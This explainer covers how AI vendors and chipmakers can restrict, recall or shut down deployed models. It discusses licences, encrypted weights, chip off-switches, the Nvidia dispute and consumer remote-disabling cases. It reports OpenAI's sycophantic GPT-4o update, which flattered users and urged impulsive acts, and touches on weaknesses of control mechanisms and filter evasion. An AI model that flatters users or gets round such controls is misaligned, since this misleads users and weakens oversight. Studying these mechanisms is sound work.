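# Vendor remote control over deployed AI: safety recall and state sovereignty

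## What a vendor can still do to a model after deployment

Vendor remote control over AI means that a company supplying an AI model, or a device that contains one, can change, limit or stop the product while a customer is using it, without the customer's cooperation. The company can use this control to withdraw a dangerous model or to cut off a customer who has come to rely on the model. A government with authority over the company can also force it to cut customers off. How much control the vendor keeps depends largely on how it delivered the model.

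A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patient records could get the same model from a vendor in four ways. A *hosted model* runs on computers that the vendor or its cloud partner controls, and the hospital sends text to it over a network. A *static deployment* runs on the hospital's own machines and changes only when the hospital accepts a new version. The vendor could also build the model into a device, such as a bedside terminal, that regularly fetches new software. Finally, the vendor could publish the model's parameters, the numbers that training produced, as *open weights*, which anyone can download and the vendor cannot take back.

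The table shows what the vendor can do in each case by technical means alone. Restricting a model means narrowing what it does or whom it serves while leaving it running. Rolling it back means replacing the current version with an earlier one. The answers in the static column hold only if the software has no expiring licence and the chips have no remote lock.

| Vendor action | Hosted model | Static deployment | Device that takes updates | Open weights |
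|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch use | Yes | No | Yes, if the device reports back | No |
| Update | Yes | Only if the customer installs the new version | Yes, when the device connects | Only by publishing a new version; old copies stay as they are |
| Restrict | Yes | No | Yes, by an update | No |
| Roll back | Yes | No; the customer picks the version | Yes, by an update | No; users keep whatever version they have |
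| Suspend | Yes | No | Yes, by an update | No |
| Permanently disable | Yes | No | Yes, by an update | No |

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the vendor or its partner runs, so the first column has no gaps. Under the May 2024 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the company counts the text in each prompt and response for paying customers and records when its safety filters trigger. A vendor can also push updates directly. According to TechTarget's *What businesses really need from an AI off switch*, in April 2026 Google gave its Gemini model default access to the email, files, chats and calendars of every user of its office software. The feature went live within three days of the announcement, but an administrator who switched off a data source could wait up to 48 hours for the change to take full effect.

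A static deployment removes nearly all of this control. The best public evidence comes from a lawsuit that grew out of a contract dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could no longer reach the models it had supplied for military systems. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it could not "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model, and the government did not rebut it. The company cannot see users' prompts. The government version of Claude contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To make even an improvement, Anthropic has to supply a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before operational use.

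Anthropic argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, that it can influence the military's models only before deployment. This is a litigant's account of itself, but it agrees with what the district court found. Influence before deployment still matters because training determines which requests a model tends to refuse, and the deployed copy keeps those tendencies. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic and its partners then arranged access that suited the agency.

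Civilian customers can buy something close to the military arrangement. Google offers Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a package of hardware and software for a customer's own premises. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had no on-premises version of their latest models when Google announced the plan. One edition is "air-gapped", meaning it runs with no connection to the internet or to Google. Google instructs staff to download the software elsewhere, check that the file is intact and carry it in on a portable drive. In the other edition, the model runs on dedicated hardware that Google manages and that connects to the customer's local network. SiliconANGLE (2025) also listed "zero-touch updates" among the platform's features. The vendor can therefore reach a model in the hospital's own basement only if it has a working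 path to the machine, and a buyer would want to know who can close that path.

The device is a middle case because its vendor can do almost anything to it while it is connected to the network, but nothing once the owner disconnects it. An owner who disconnects it also gives up later fixes.

A vendor has no way to remotely control copies of a model it released with open weights, and often has no list of who has them. When Google announced *Gemma 4*, it reported more than 400 million downloads of its open Gemma models and more than 100,000 variants made by other developers.

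### The range of vendor actions

A vendor that hosts its model has many options short of switching it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents, sorted them into five groups:

- **Users.** The vendor blocks particular people or organisations, or keeps a list of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.
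- **Frequency.** It caps the number of prompts per hour, or the number of applications that may run on the model.
- **Capabilities.** It shortens the text the model can consider at once, filters out answers that look like malware or viral genomes, or stops customers from training the model further.
- **Uses.** It forbids high-stakes applications, or cuts the model off from tools such as a web browser.
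- **Shutdown.** It pulls the model from the market, powers off the computers, deletes the model, or bars its return until an independent review approves it.

The order runs roughly from mild to severe for the vendor's customers as a whole, but a measure that is mild overall can be severe for a single customer. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from Claude. That counts as a user restriction on this scale, though it was a shutdown for the firms affected.

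O'Brien and his co-authors describe two hypothetical incidents that show when a partial measure is enough. In one, a developer raises its hourly limit on prompts, and people start using the model to run swarms of software agents, some of which try to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. In the other, attackers get past the model's filters and extract instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The developer considers exempting its approved customers again, but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts too, and removes the model entirely. Approved customers, which could include hospitals, then lose the model as well and move to a *fallback*, meaning a weaker system or human staff.

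In two of the easier shutdowns so far, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many people could build anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues expected companies to become less willing to act as more customers depend on a model. They limited their scheme to models whose developers control access, because restrictions on openly released models are "largely unenforceable".

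The EU's AI Act names and defines two of the stronger measures, as the European Commission's *Article 3* shows. A *recall* is any measure aimed at returning an AI system to its provider, or at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of it, once it has reached deployers, the people and organisations that use it for anything other than personal purposes. A *withdrawal* is a measure that aims to stop a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Amendments in 2026 added terms to the article but left these two unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

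For a hosted model, withdrawal and recall can be a single act, because closing the service shuts out both new and existing customers. The publisher of an open-weight model can withdraw it by taking down its own download page, but can recall it only by asking people to delete their copies. Such a request would seem to count as a recall even if half the recipients ignored it, since the legal definition depends on the measure's aim. The definition also does not specify a reason for the measure. In everyday use, a recall implies a fault or a danger, so it helps to distinguish the two senses when a government orders a vendor to disable something that works well.

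### Ability, right and exposure to orders

People use the phrase *kill switch* for any mechanism that lets a distant party stop a system. The phrase conflates three questions: whether the vendor can technically stop the system, whether law or contract permits it to, and whether someone else can order it to.

A vendor can have a contractual right to restrict a model without the technical ability to do so. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which govern the Gemma models before Gemma 4, give Google the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" when it reasonably believes that a user has broken the terms. If Google ends the agreement over a breach, the user must delete every copy. But the weights are on the user's own disk, so to enforce the terms Google would have to find the user and perhaps sue. The rules on military use of Claude are similar, and the district court called them "a purely contractual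 limit".

A vendor may be able to change a deployed model without having the right to do so. TechTarget described contracts that require a software vendor to get the customer's approval before it introduces certain AI functions. A vendor that signs one still runs the update servers, so it could release a new function without approval, but that would breach the contract. Every vendor answers to some court and could therefore receive an order, but this gap between what it can do and what it is permitted to do exists even without one.

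Gemma 4 is an almost pure case of exposure to legal orders without control over the model. In its *Gemma 4* (2026) licensing announcement, Google adopted Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants permanent rights and has no list of forbidden uses. Google gave up the contractual control it had kept over earlier versions, and it never had technical control over downloaded copies. A court or government could still order Google to act against the model, and Google would have to obey, but it could do so only by closing its own download pages and services.

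A vendor's ability to change a product remotely becomes a problem when others can force the vendor to use it, and the standard example is a television recorder. Jonathan Zittrain (2008), in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, described how TiVo, an early maker of digital video recorders, sued the satellite broadcaster EchoStar for patent infringement and won. In August 2006 a federal court in Texas gave EchoStar thirty days to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing units that customers already had. EchoStar did not want to disable recording on the millions of boxes in customers' homes, but it could do so with a software update because the boxes regularly contacted its servers for new software. When Zittrain wrote, the order was on hold during an appeal and no recorders had been disabled. There was a precedent in a 2001 case, in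 which a court ordered the internet provider AOL to use a live update to remove a disputed music player from its users' copies of its software.

EchoStar's recorders endangered nobody, and the order benefited a business rival. Zittrain used the case to argue that a producer may make changes its customers do not want because somebody compels it to. A vendor's promise never to misuse a shutdown power therefore protects the customer only from the vendor, not from others who can compel the vendor to act. Some contracts anticipate such compulsion. In its general terms of May 2024, Google promised reasonable notice before ending a service or making a harmful change to one, except in urgent situations such as "responding to legal requirements".

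Many such requirements come from sanctions and export controls. Sanctions are legal bans or limits that a government places on dealings with particular people, companies, industries or countries, usually to punish conduct or force a change in it. A vendor under that government's law must stop serving the target even if the product is harmless and the customer has paid. Export controls prohibit sending certain goods, software and technical information abroad, or providing them to foreign nationals, without the government's permission. They depend largely on the item and what it can do, so a vendor may have to withhold one powerful model from a foreign customer but be free to sell that customer its other models. Either can lead to a *compelled cut-off*, in which a government orders or legally forces a vendor to withdraw service.

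### Active and passive control

EchoStar's update would have been active control, in which the vendor sends a command that changes or stops the product. In passive control, the vendor withholds something, such as a security fix, technical help or a renewed licence. Passive control does not require access to the customer's machines, so the vendor keeps it in a static deployment, where active control is no longer possible.

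A hospital with Google's air-gapped system could run it for a long time without Google's help, but the next release has to come from Google's servers before anyone can carry it in on a drive. If Google refused to provide it, the installed model would still work exactly as before, since a static model cannot degrade on its own, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted of Claude. Over time, though, security holes would go unpatched and newer software would stop working with the old. If a licence lapses, the customer loses the right to use the model, but the model itself stops only if the vendor built in a check.

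This makes passive control nearly useless for a safety recall, because the dangerous version keeps running. It could work well as pressure on a customer over a few years. *Strategies for a Generative Future* (Zittrain 2008) points out that customers of older software could keep an old version if they disliked the new one. Users of a hosted service, however, may find that it has changed overnight.

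### Tethered appliances

Zittrain called products like the EchoStar box *tethered appliances*. They are appliances because they are easy to use and hard to tinker with, and tethered because the vendor can change them remotely long after the sale. He wrote that a toaster remains a toaster once somebody has bought it. The owner of a tethered appliance has something closer to a rental, even after paying the full price.

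Zittrain distinguished three ways in which whoever controls the tether can control behaviour. They can design limits into the product before sale, alter particular units afterwards, as in the EchoStar order, or use the product for surveillance. The FBI had at least once secretly ordered a carmaker to turn on the microphone of a car's built-in assistance system and use it as a listening device. AI models fit this scheme well, except that a refusal trained into a model needs no tether. It remains in static copies and open weights, at least until somebody retrains the model.

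He objected partly because a regulator with a perfect means of enforcement would also enforce any misreading of the law completely. He also argued that the technology would move easily to countries where no independent court stands between the government and the vendor. But he saw a benefit too, because a court that can recall a product later has less reason to block it at the start and can let people use it while the case goes on. The same reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to release a model whose dangers it does not fully know.

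A reviewer quoted on the Technology Liberation Front blog accused Zittrain of posing a false choice, since tethered and open products can exist side by side. The reviewer has a fair case, as one company, Google, sells both hosted and air-gapped models and also gives away open weights. But this variety does little for a hospital that has built its routines around one hosted model and has no fallback when the service stops, or for a developer that discovers a serious danger in weights it has already published. Each would want the other's arrangement, which leaves open who should hold which of these powers, and over which models and customers.

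## How remote shutdown works and what it cannot reach

A vendor can stop a model it hosts by changing something on its own computers. It can stop a copy on somebody else's machine by withholding something the copy needs and only the vendor can supply, such as a licence or a decryption key, but it has to build in that dependence before delivery.

| Mechanism | How fast it acts | What it can single out | If the connection fails |
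|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking an account or key on a hosted model | Usually minutes | One customer or one application | The customer has no service anyway |
| Adding a filter or returning to an older version of a hosted model | Minutes for a filter, sometimes days for a version | One kind of request, or everyone on a version | The customer has no service anyway |
| Letting a licence lapse on an installed model | Whatever time the licence has left | One installation | The model runs until the licence expires |
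| Refusing the key to encrypted weights | At the next restart | One machine | A running copy continues, but cannot restart |
| Refusing a licence to a chip | When the chip's allowance runs out | One chip and everything running on it | The chip runs until it uses up its allowance or loses power |

### Hosted models

A customer's software sends a secret string, the API key, with every request to a hosted model, and the vendor's servers check the key before running the model. Once the vendor revokes the key, the next request fails. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of controlling AI through computing resources and listed this kind of access control among those ready now.

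A vendor can have trouble identifying whom to cut off. O'Brien and colleagues point out that paying customers are easy to identify, but people who reach the model through another company's application are not. To stop one of them, the vendor may have to close the application's account, which cuts off all its other users. A vendor that has to exclude people by nationality has the same problem on a larger scale. A customer who loses access can also move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

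Filters are more precise because they screen requests or answers for dangerous material and leave other work alone, but they must recognise the danger. If the fault lies in the model's general behaviour, the vendor can instead send requests to an older version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes doing this with GPT-4o, a model then in use in ChatGPT. An update released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts, and OpenAI began the rollback on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company conceded that one default personality could not suit them all. A rollback likewise changes that default for everyone. It also works only if the older version lacks the fault, and O'Brien and colleagues advise a developer who is unsure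 to pull earlier versions too.

### Licences that expire

Microsoft sells AI software in *containers*, packages that customers run on their own machines. Some can run offline as long as a licence file remains valid. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, Microsoft employee navba-MSFT (2024) told a customer that trial licences last three months, after which offline use requires an annual licence. The licence file also serves as a key that decrypts some of the files in the container, so a customer cannot bypass the licence just by deleting a date check. As a result, an old licence may fail to open a new version of the container, and an administrator who installs an update without fetching the matching licence can shut the system down by accident.

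Suppose a hospital runs a model under a 30-day licence and renews it on the last day. The vendor can stop the model by refusing the next renewal, without sending a command. The model then runs until the current licence expires, which could be tomorrow or 30 days away. If a flood cuts the hospital's network and no renewal arrives, the model also stops when the licence expires. The software cannot distinguish an outage from a hostile cut-off, because in both cases it has received no valid licence.

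The hospital could protect itself from outages by renewing early. If it fetches a new 30-day licence every 10 days, it always has at least 20 days left and can survive any outage shorter than that. But the vendor then needs between 20 and 30 days to withdraw the model. In general, if a licence lasts *L* days and the customer renews every *r* days, withdrawal takes between *L − r* and *L* days, and *L − r* is also the longest outage the customer can be sure of surviving. A vendor therefore cannot guarantee a faster recall without making the customer more vulnerable to outages. A one-day licence, for example, would allow recall within a day, but a weekend network fault would stop the hospital's model.

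Some products have much shorter limits on running offline. According to Crucial Exams' *Microsoft Azure AI Engineer Associate AI-102 Practice Question*, a study aid and therefore a weak source, a connected Azure AI container that loses contact with Microsoft retries every 10 to 15 minutes and stops serving after about ten failures, or roughly two hours. The check exists for billing, but it would also stop a model that a hospital was using. Mathur (2024), in *Billing endpoint cannot reach while starting the disconnected container*, described a translation container that would not start because the billing service rejected it, although Mathur could find no firewall or proxy blocking the connection.

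### Encrypted weights

An administrator with full control of a machine can often read its memory, copy the decrypted model and run it elsewhere without the licence check. To prevent this, a vendor can encrypt the weights and release the key only to hardware that proves its identity. The hardware must have a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor isolated from the operating system and the machine's owner.

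Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a sealed area that the customer cannot read. As Ansari describes it, Nvidia fuses secret keys into each chip at the factory, and at start-up the chip checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. The chip can then issue a signed report on its own state, a step known as attestation. A model vendor's server could check this report and then send the model's decryption key into the sealed area.

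The vendor can withhold the key from a single machine, but that does not stop a copy already running with its key in memory. To stop that copy sooner, the vendor would have to make the key expire every few days or hours, which brings back the trade-off between quick recall and surviving an outage.

The hardware protection may also fail. Researchers have repeatedly broken SGX, an earlier Intel design, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Ansari also reported that the protection on Nvidia's chips did not yet cover work spread across several chips, which the largest models require, though Nvidia had indicated that it would add this. A single successful extraction would permanently defeat the scheme, because the thief would then have the model as an ordinary file that needs no key.

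### Controls in the chip

A lock in the chip stops whatever is running on it, regardless of who made the model, so a chipmaker or a government would more likely hold the lock than a model vendor. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme called offline licensing. A licence permits a set amount of computation, which a meter in the chip counts, and the chip slows down or stops when that amount runs out. The licence carries a signature to prevent forgery, a serial number to prevent reuse and a device number that ties it to one chip. Intel already sells processors with functions that customers unlock by buying a licence.

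The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. Petrie rejects the idea of a shutdown command because nobody can reliably send one to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. The chip has a "deadman's switch" instead, which stops it unless permission keeps arriving. Thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, each control some minor but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block works as follows:

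1. When the chip powers on, the block has an allowance of zero and its operation is off.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to whoever authorises use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block switches its operation off again.

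A thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to repair a network fault. But if a hospital lost power as well as its network, its chips would restart with an allowance of zero, even if the old licence had days left. They would stay off until somebody obtained new licences another way, such as the satellite link or hand-carried storage devices that Petrie suggests.

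Turning off a whole chip would also stop other work on the same system. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls this too drastic and proposes hardware that slows AI by an adjustable amount, only when necessary. One licensing scheme that Ansari reviewed would leave an unlicensed chip with 1% of its performance. This is nominally less severe than a shutdown, but a hospital could hardly run a large language model on such a chip.

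Permission could depend on place as well as time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to work at all. To check a chip's location, trusted servers at known locations send it a challenge and time its reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because congestion or an indirect route can also cause delay. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a regulator could treat a chip that replies slowly as though it were in a forbidden country. If the lock acted on that assumption, an honest customer with a poor connection would lose the use of the chip.

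None of these chip locks is ready to withstand a determined state. Ansari classed hardware off-switches as still needing research and cited an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years for the new chips to become widespread. A firmware update might add licences to existing chips sooner, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers it very unlikely that these would hold against state attackers. An update might not be able to fix a flaw in the hardware, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that millions of expensive chips could need replacing. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) concentrate on checks that governments could have in place within about a year, covering where chips are, who uses them and for what. Such checks could show a government that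 somebody had diverted a chip, but would not enable the government to turn it off.

### Stopping or continuing when contact is lost

Anyone who builds a remote shutdown has to decide what the system does when it receives no signal from the vendor. If it keeps running, a customer can defeat the shutdown by unplugging the network cable, but if it stops, anyone who can cut that cable can shut the system down.

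Whether a system should lock or keep running when it loses contact with the vendor depends on whom the designer distrusts. Petrie is mainly concerned with a secret, well-funded project trying to unlock thousands of stolen chips, and a lock that opened whenever it lost contact would be useless against it. A hospital isn't trying to evade a recall, and it is most likely to lose contact during a storm or a cyberattack, when losing another system would do the most harm. It seems better for the hospital's system to keep running, even though a recall notice may arrive late.

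A grace period is a compromise between the two. Its length could also vary by task, so that after a day without contact the hospital's model might still summarise records but no longer order drugs. This works only if the vendor and customer agree in advance which tasks are safe to leave running and staff have practised the fallback for the rest.

### Published and stolen weights

All of these mechanisms work only if the vendor or chipmaker still has something the user needs. Someone who has downloaded unencrypted weights needs nothing more from either, because any sufficiently powerful computer can run them, and an exact copy takes minutes to make. A publisher could ship the weights with software that checks for a licence, but users can load them into other software that does not. Someone who steals the weights can also run them freely, unless the stolen file is encrypted and the thief does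 not have the key.

A publisher that finds a serious danger after release can still warn users and explain how to guard against the fault, though a detailed warning may also teach attackers how to exploit it. It can correct the next version, which careful users will install but malicious users will not. It can also ask the sites that host copies to remove them. Removal makes the model harder to find for people who do not yet have it, but it does not affect private copies, and anyone holding one can upload it again under another name. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model on their machines, one of the access controls that Ansari lists, but this does not stop users who have their own hardware.

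These measures may be worth taking when few people have the model and the danger is new. But nobody can confirm that every copy is gone, so in practice they do not amount to a recall.

A leaked model can also force the withdrawal of other models. In the pathogen scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the attackers used another company's leaked model to help them get past a hosted model's filters. The hosted model's developer withdrew it, although the developer had not lost control of it. The developer then obtained a copy of the leaked model and trained its defences against it.

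*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that limits built into chips would bind even hostile users, wherever the hardware went. This would work only on new chips with the controls installed. A meter that counts operations also cannot distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size, so the authoriser could stop the machine but would need other evidence of what it was running.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

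A remote shutdown mechanism can itself be stolen, broken or abused. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, made this objection in August 2025 in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches and called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compared a built-in kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. Nvidia chips run in MRI machines and air-traffic radar as well as data centres, so the harm from a hijacked switch could spread well beyond AI.

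Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It was designed to let the government read encrypted messages using keys held in reserve. Researchers found basic flaws, and Nvidia argued that the mere existence of the back door had undermined users' confidence. The comparison is only partly fair. Petrie's design stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract, and a publicly announced lock differs from a secret back door, although Nvidia conflates the two in its statement. Nvidia's case is stronger on another point, because both schemes make a great many machines depend on a small number of keys.

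The company also had a commercial reason to speak. China's internet regulator had just summoned it over the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), the regulator said US AI experts had claimed that Nvidia's chips could track their location and shut down remotely. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* noted that Nvidia published its denial in English and Chinese. The episode does support the company's point about confidence, since suspicion alone put its sales at risk.

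Meanwhile, Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed site audits, certificates from American companies and timed signals to a trusted server as acceptable methods. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), they put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

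The bill cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (*Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed. Congress had not yet passed the package. The measure Faisal describes would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. That falls short of a remote off switch, but a government that knew where every chip was would have half of what it needs to lock chips by region.

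In 2025 Nvidia argued that optional software under the user's control was the proper alternative to hardware controls. But on 30 November 2026 it announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Faisal's account does not mention any power to disable a chip.

### Accidents, stolen keys and safeguards

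A vendor can crash its customers' computers by mistake through a remote channel, and the largest case involved the security company CrowdStrike. Its Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives new instructions for spotting attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that made Windows crash. A bug in its checking software had let the file through. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

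By the time CrowdStrike withdrew the file, it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft figures reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). Withdrawing it protected computers that connected later but did not repair those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors to come back online, according to the company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The shutdown was unintended, but it shows that any vendor whose updates reach this deep into a system has a kill switch, even if it never planned one.

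CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file went through a separate, faster channel that had neither safeguard. The company promised to send such files first to a small test group and then to progressively larger ones, to give customers more control over timing, and to commission outside reviews.

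Releasing CrowdStrike's faulty update in stages would probably have contained the damage. Staging an urgent recall is harder, because each stage leaves the dangerous model running longer on some installations. CrowdStrike had not staged updates on its fast channel for much the same reason, since it was trying to keep up with new attacks. A vendor could still test a shutdown on a few installations for a few minutes before extending it, so that a mistake caught there would not affect the rest.

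Signing updates and licences stops an outsider from forging a shutdown, because the customer's machine can confirm that a command came from the vendor and that nobody altered it on the way. Signing would not have stopped CrowdStrike's file, which came from CrowdStrike itself, and it does not help once an attacker has the signing key. In Petrie's design, a thief with the key could bypass the lock by issuing unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie would therefore keep encrypted backups in several places and use different keys for different batches of chips.

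He would also require several independent parties to cooperate before anyone could use a key, so that one corrupt or hacked party could not act alone. This makes a wrongful cut-off harder with an ordinary shutdown command, but can make it easier with a deadman's switch, because the parties must then agree to keep the chips running. If all of them must sign, any one can stop the chips by refusing or failing to answer. Letting a single signature renew the licence would remove that danger, but one stolen key could then keep a stolen chip running. Ansari found proposals to require agreement among several countries before anyone disables a chip, but no detailed design.

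## Remote disabling of consumer products and farm machinery

CrowdStrike's crash was an accident, but most companies that have disabled their customers' products did so on purpose. Three questions help judge these cases: did the owner agree, did the action protect anyone, and could an owner who lost out get a remedy? The table gives short answers.

| Case | Did the owner agree? | Whom did it protect? | What remedy followed? |
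|---|---|---|---|
| Kindle books, 2009 | No | The copyright holder | Refund, apology and a legal settlement limiting future deletions |
| Revolv hub, 2016 | No | Nobody | Full refunds, after complaints |
| Cars with starter interrupts | Yes, in the loan contract | The lender | A court judgment, against a bankrupt company |
| Replika, 2023 | No | Children, at least in intention | Earlier users could restore the old version after seven weeks |
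| GPT-4o, August 2025 | No specific agreement or warning | Nobody in particular | Paying users got it back within days, until 2026 |
| Melitopol machines, 2022 | Apparently, since the owner was the victim of the theft | The owner, in part | None; the thieves kept the machines |
| Deere repair locks | Only by buying the machine | Mainly Deere and its dealers | Two settlements in 2026, both needing final court approval |

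### Deleted books and an abandoned hub

In July 2009, Amazon deleted purchased copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers. Italie (2009) reported in *Pirated copies of Orwell books pulled from Kindle* that a seller without the rights had put the books on sale through Amazon's self-service platform. When the rights holder complained, Amazon removed the books from its own systems and from customers' devices, and refunded the price. According to ABA Journal's *'Big Brother' Amazon Deleted Orwell E-Books, Some Say; Lawyer Threatens Suit*, the refund was 99 cents and the deletion reportedly broke Amazon's terms of service.

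Amazon had good reason to stop selling the books, but it is much less clear that it had to delete copies it had already sold. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Deleting Books a New Kindle Dilemma* (2009) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, as arguing that any infringement took place at the sale and that customers do not infringe copyright by reading. Privacy International's *Amazon, Big Brother, and Orwell's 1984* reports that Amazon had previously deleted unauthorised copies of the *Twilight* and *Harry Potter* books and works by Ayn Rand.

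A refund did not make up for everything customers lost. Justin Gawronski, 17, who had bought *Nineteen Eighty-Four* for his summer homework, brought a class action (Geist, 2009, *Amazon Hit With Class Action Lawsuit Over Kindle Deletion*). He complained that his notes on the book were useless without its text. Amazon had already said that it was changing its systems (quoted in Braverman, 2009, *Amazon explains Orwellian deletion*). Its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised a week after the deletions (eWeek, 2009, *Amazon CEO Bezos Apologizes for Orwell Deletion from Kindle*). Amazon later offered to restore the books along with customers' notes.

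In settling Gawronski's lawsuit, Amazon went further and promised not to delete or alter books on Kindles in the United States except in four situations: the customer agreed, the customer had not paid or wanted a refund, a court or regulator ordered it, or the deletion was necessary to protect the customer or the network, for instance from malicious code. These limits are sensible, and they would have prevented the Orwell deletions, which followed a private complaint. They would not have prevented an order like the one against EchoStar's recorders, although a rights holder must at least persuade a judge to issue one.

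Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google's parent, disabled a product by closing the service it relied on, whereas Amazon had to send a command to delete the books. Revolv, a company Nest had bought, sold a $300 hub that controlled lights, music systems and other devices, and had advertised it with a "lifetime subscription", according to *FTC's Revolv investigation*. In February 2016, Nest disclosed that the hub and its app would stop working on 15 May. Fortune (2016) quoted the company as saying that it had given 75 days' notice and would discuss compensation case by case. The decision attracted little attention until 4 April, when Arlo Gilbert, a Revolv owner, attacked it online. Within a couple of weeks, Nest was offering full refunds.

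The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, investigated the shutdown. Its staff wrote to Nest that July that reasonable customers would not have expected their hubs to become unusable. They worried that the shutdown would cause substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid, but recommended no enforcement, partly because Revolv had sold few units. Revolv's owners got refunds, but there was no ruling to protect owners of other products. The FTC later cited the case in guidance that warned other makers of connected devices about ending support.

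### Cars that stop after a missed payment

Some American car lenders install a *starter interrupt*, a device that can sound a warning or stop the car from starting when the borrower falls behind on payments. About two million vehicles had one by 2014, according to a New York Times figure cited in KCUR's *Your Car Won't Start. Did You Make The Loan Payment?* (2014). Lenders argued that the devices let them lend to people they would otherwise turn down. Borrowers usually agree to the device when they sign the loan, so this case passes the consent test more easily than the Kindle deletions do, although a borrower with bad credit and no other offer has little choice.

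Disabling a car remotely can also leave a borrower without transport in an emergency. Corkery and Silver-Greenberg (2014), in *Miss a Payment? Good Luck Moving That Car*, described a Las Vegas mother, three days behind on her payments, whose van would not start when her feverish daughter needed to go to hospital. EPIC (2017), a privacy group, complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for household lending, that lenders used the devices to track borrowers, confine them to set areas and disable cars in remote or dangerous places.

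The best evidence on how lenders use the devices comes from the CFPB's case against USASF Servicing, which collected car loans in the south-eastern United States. According to the CFPB's 2023 complaint, the company's procedure was to make the car beep for ten seconds whenever the borrower turned it on or off during the first four days after a missed payment, and to disable the car on the fifth day. Staff were not supposed to use the device if the borrower had promised to pay.

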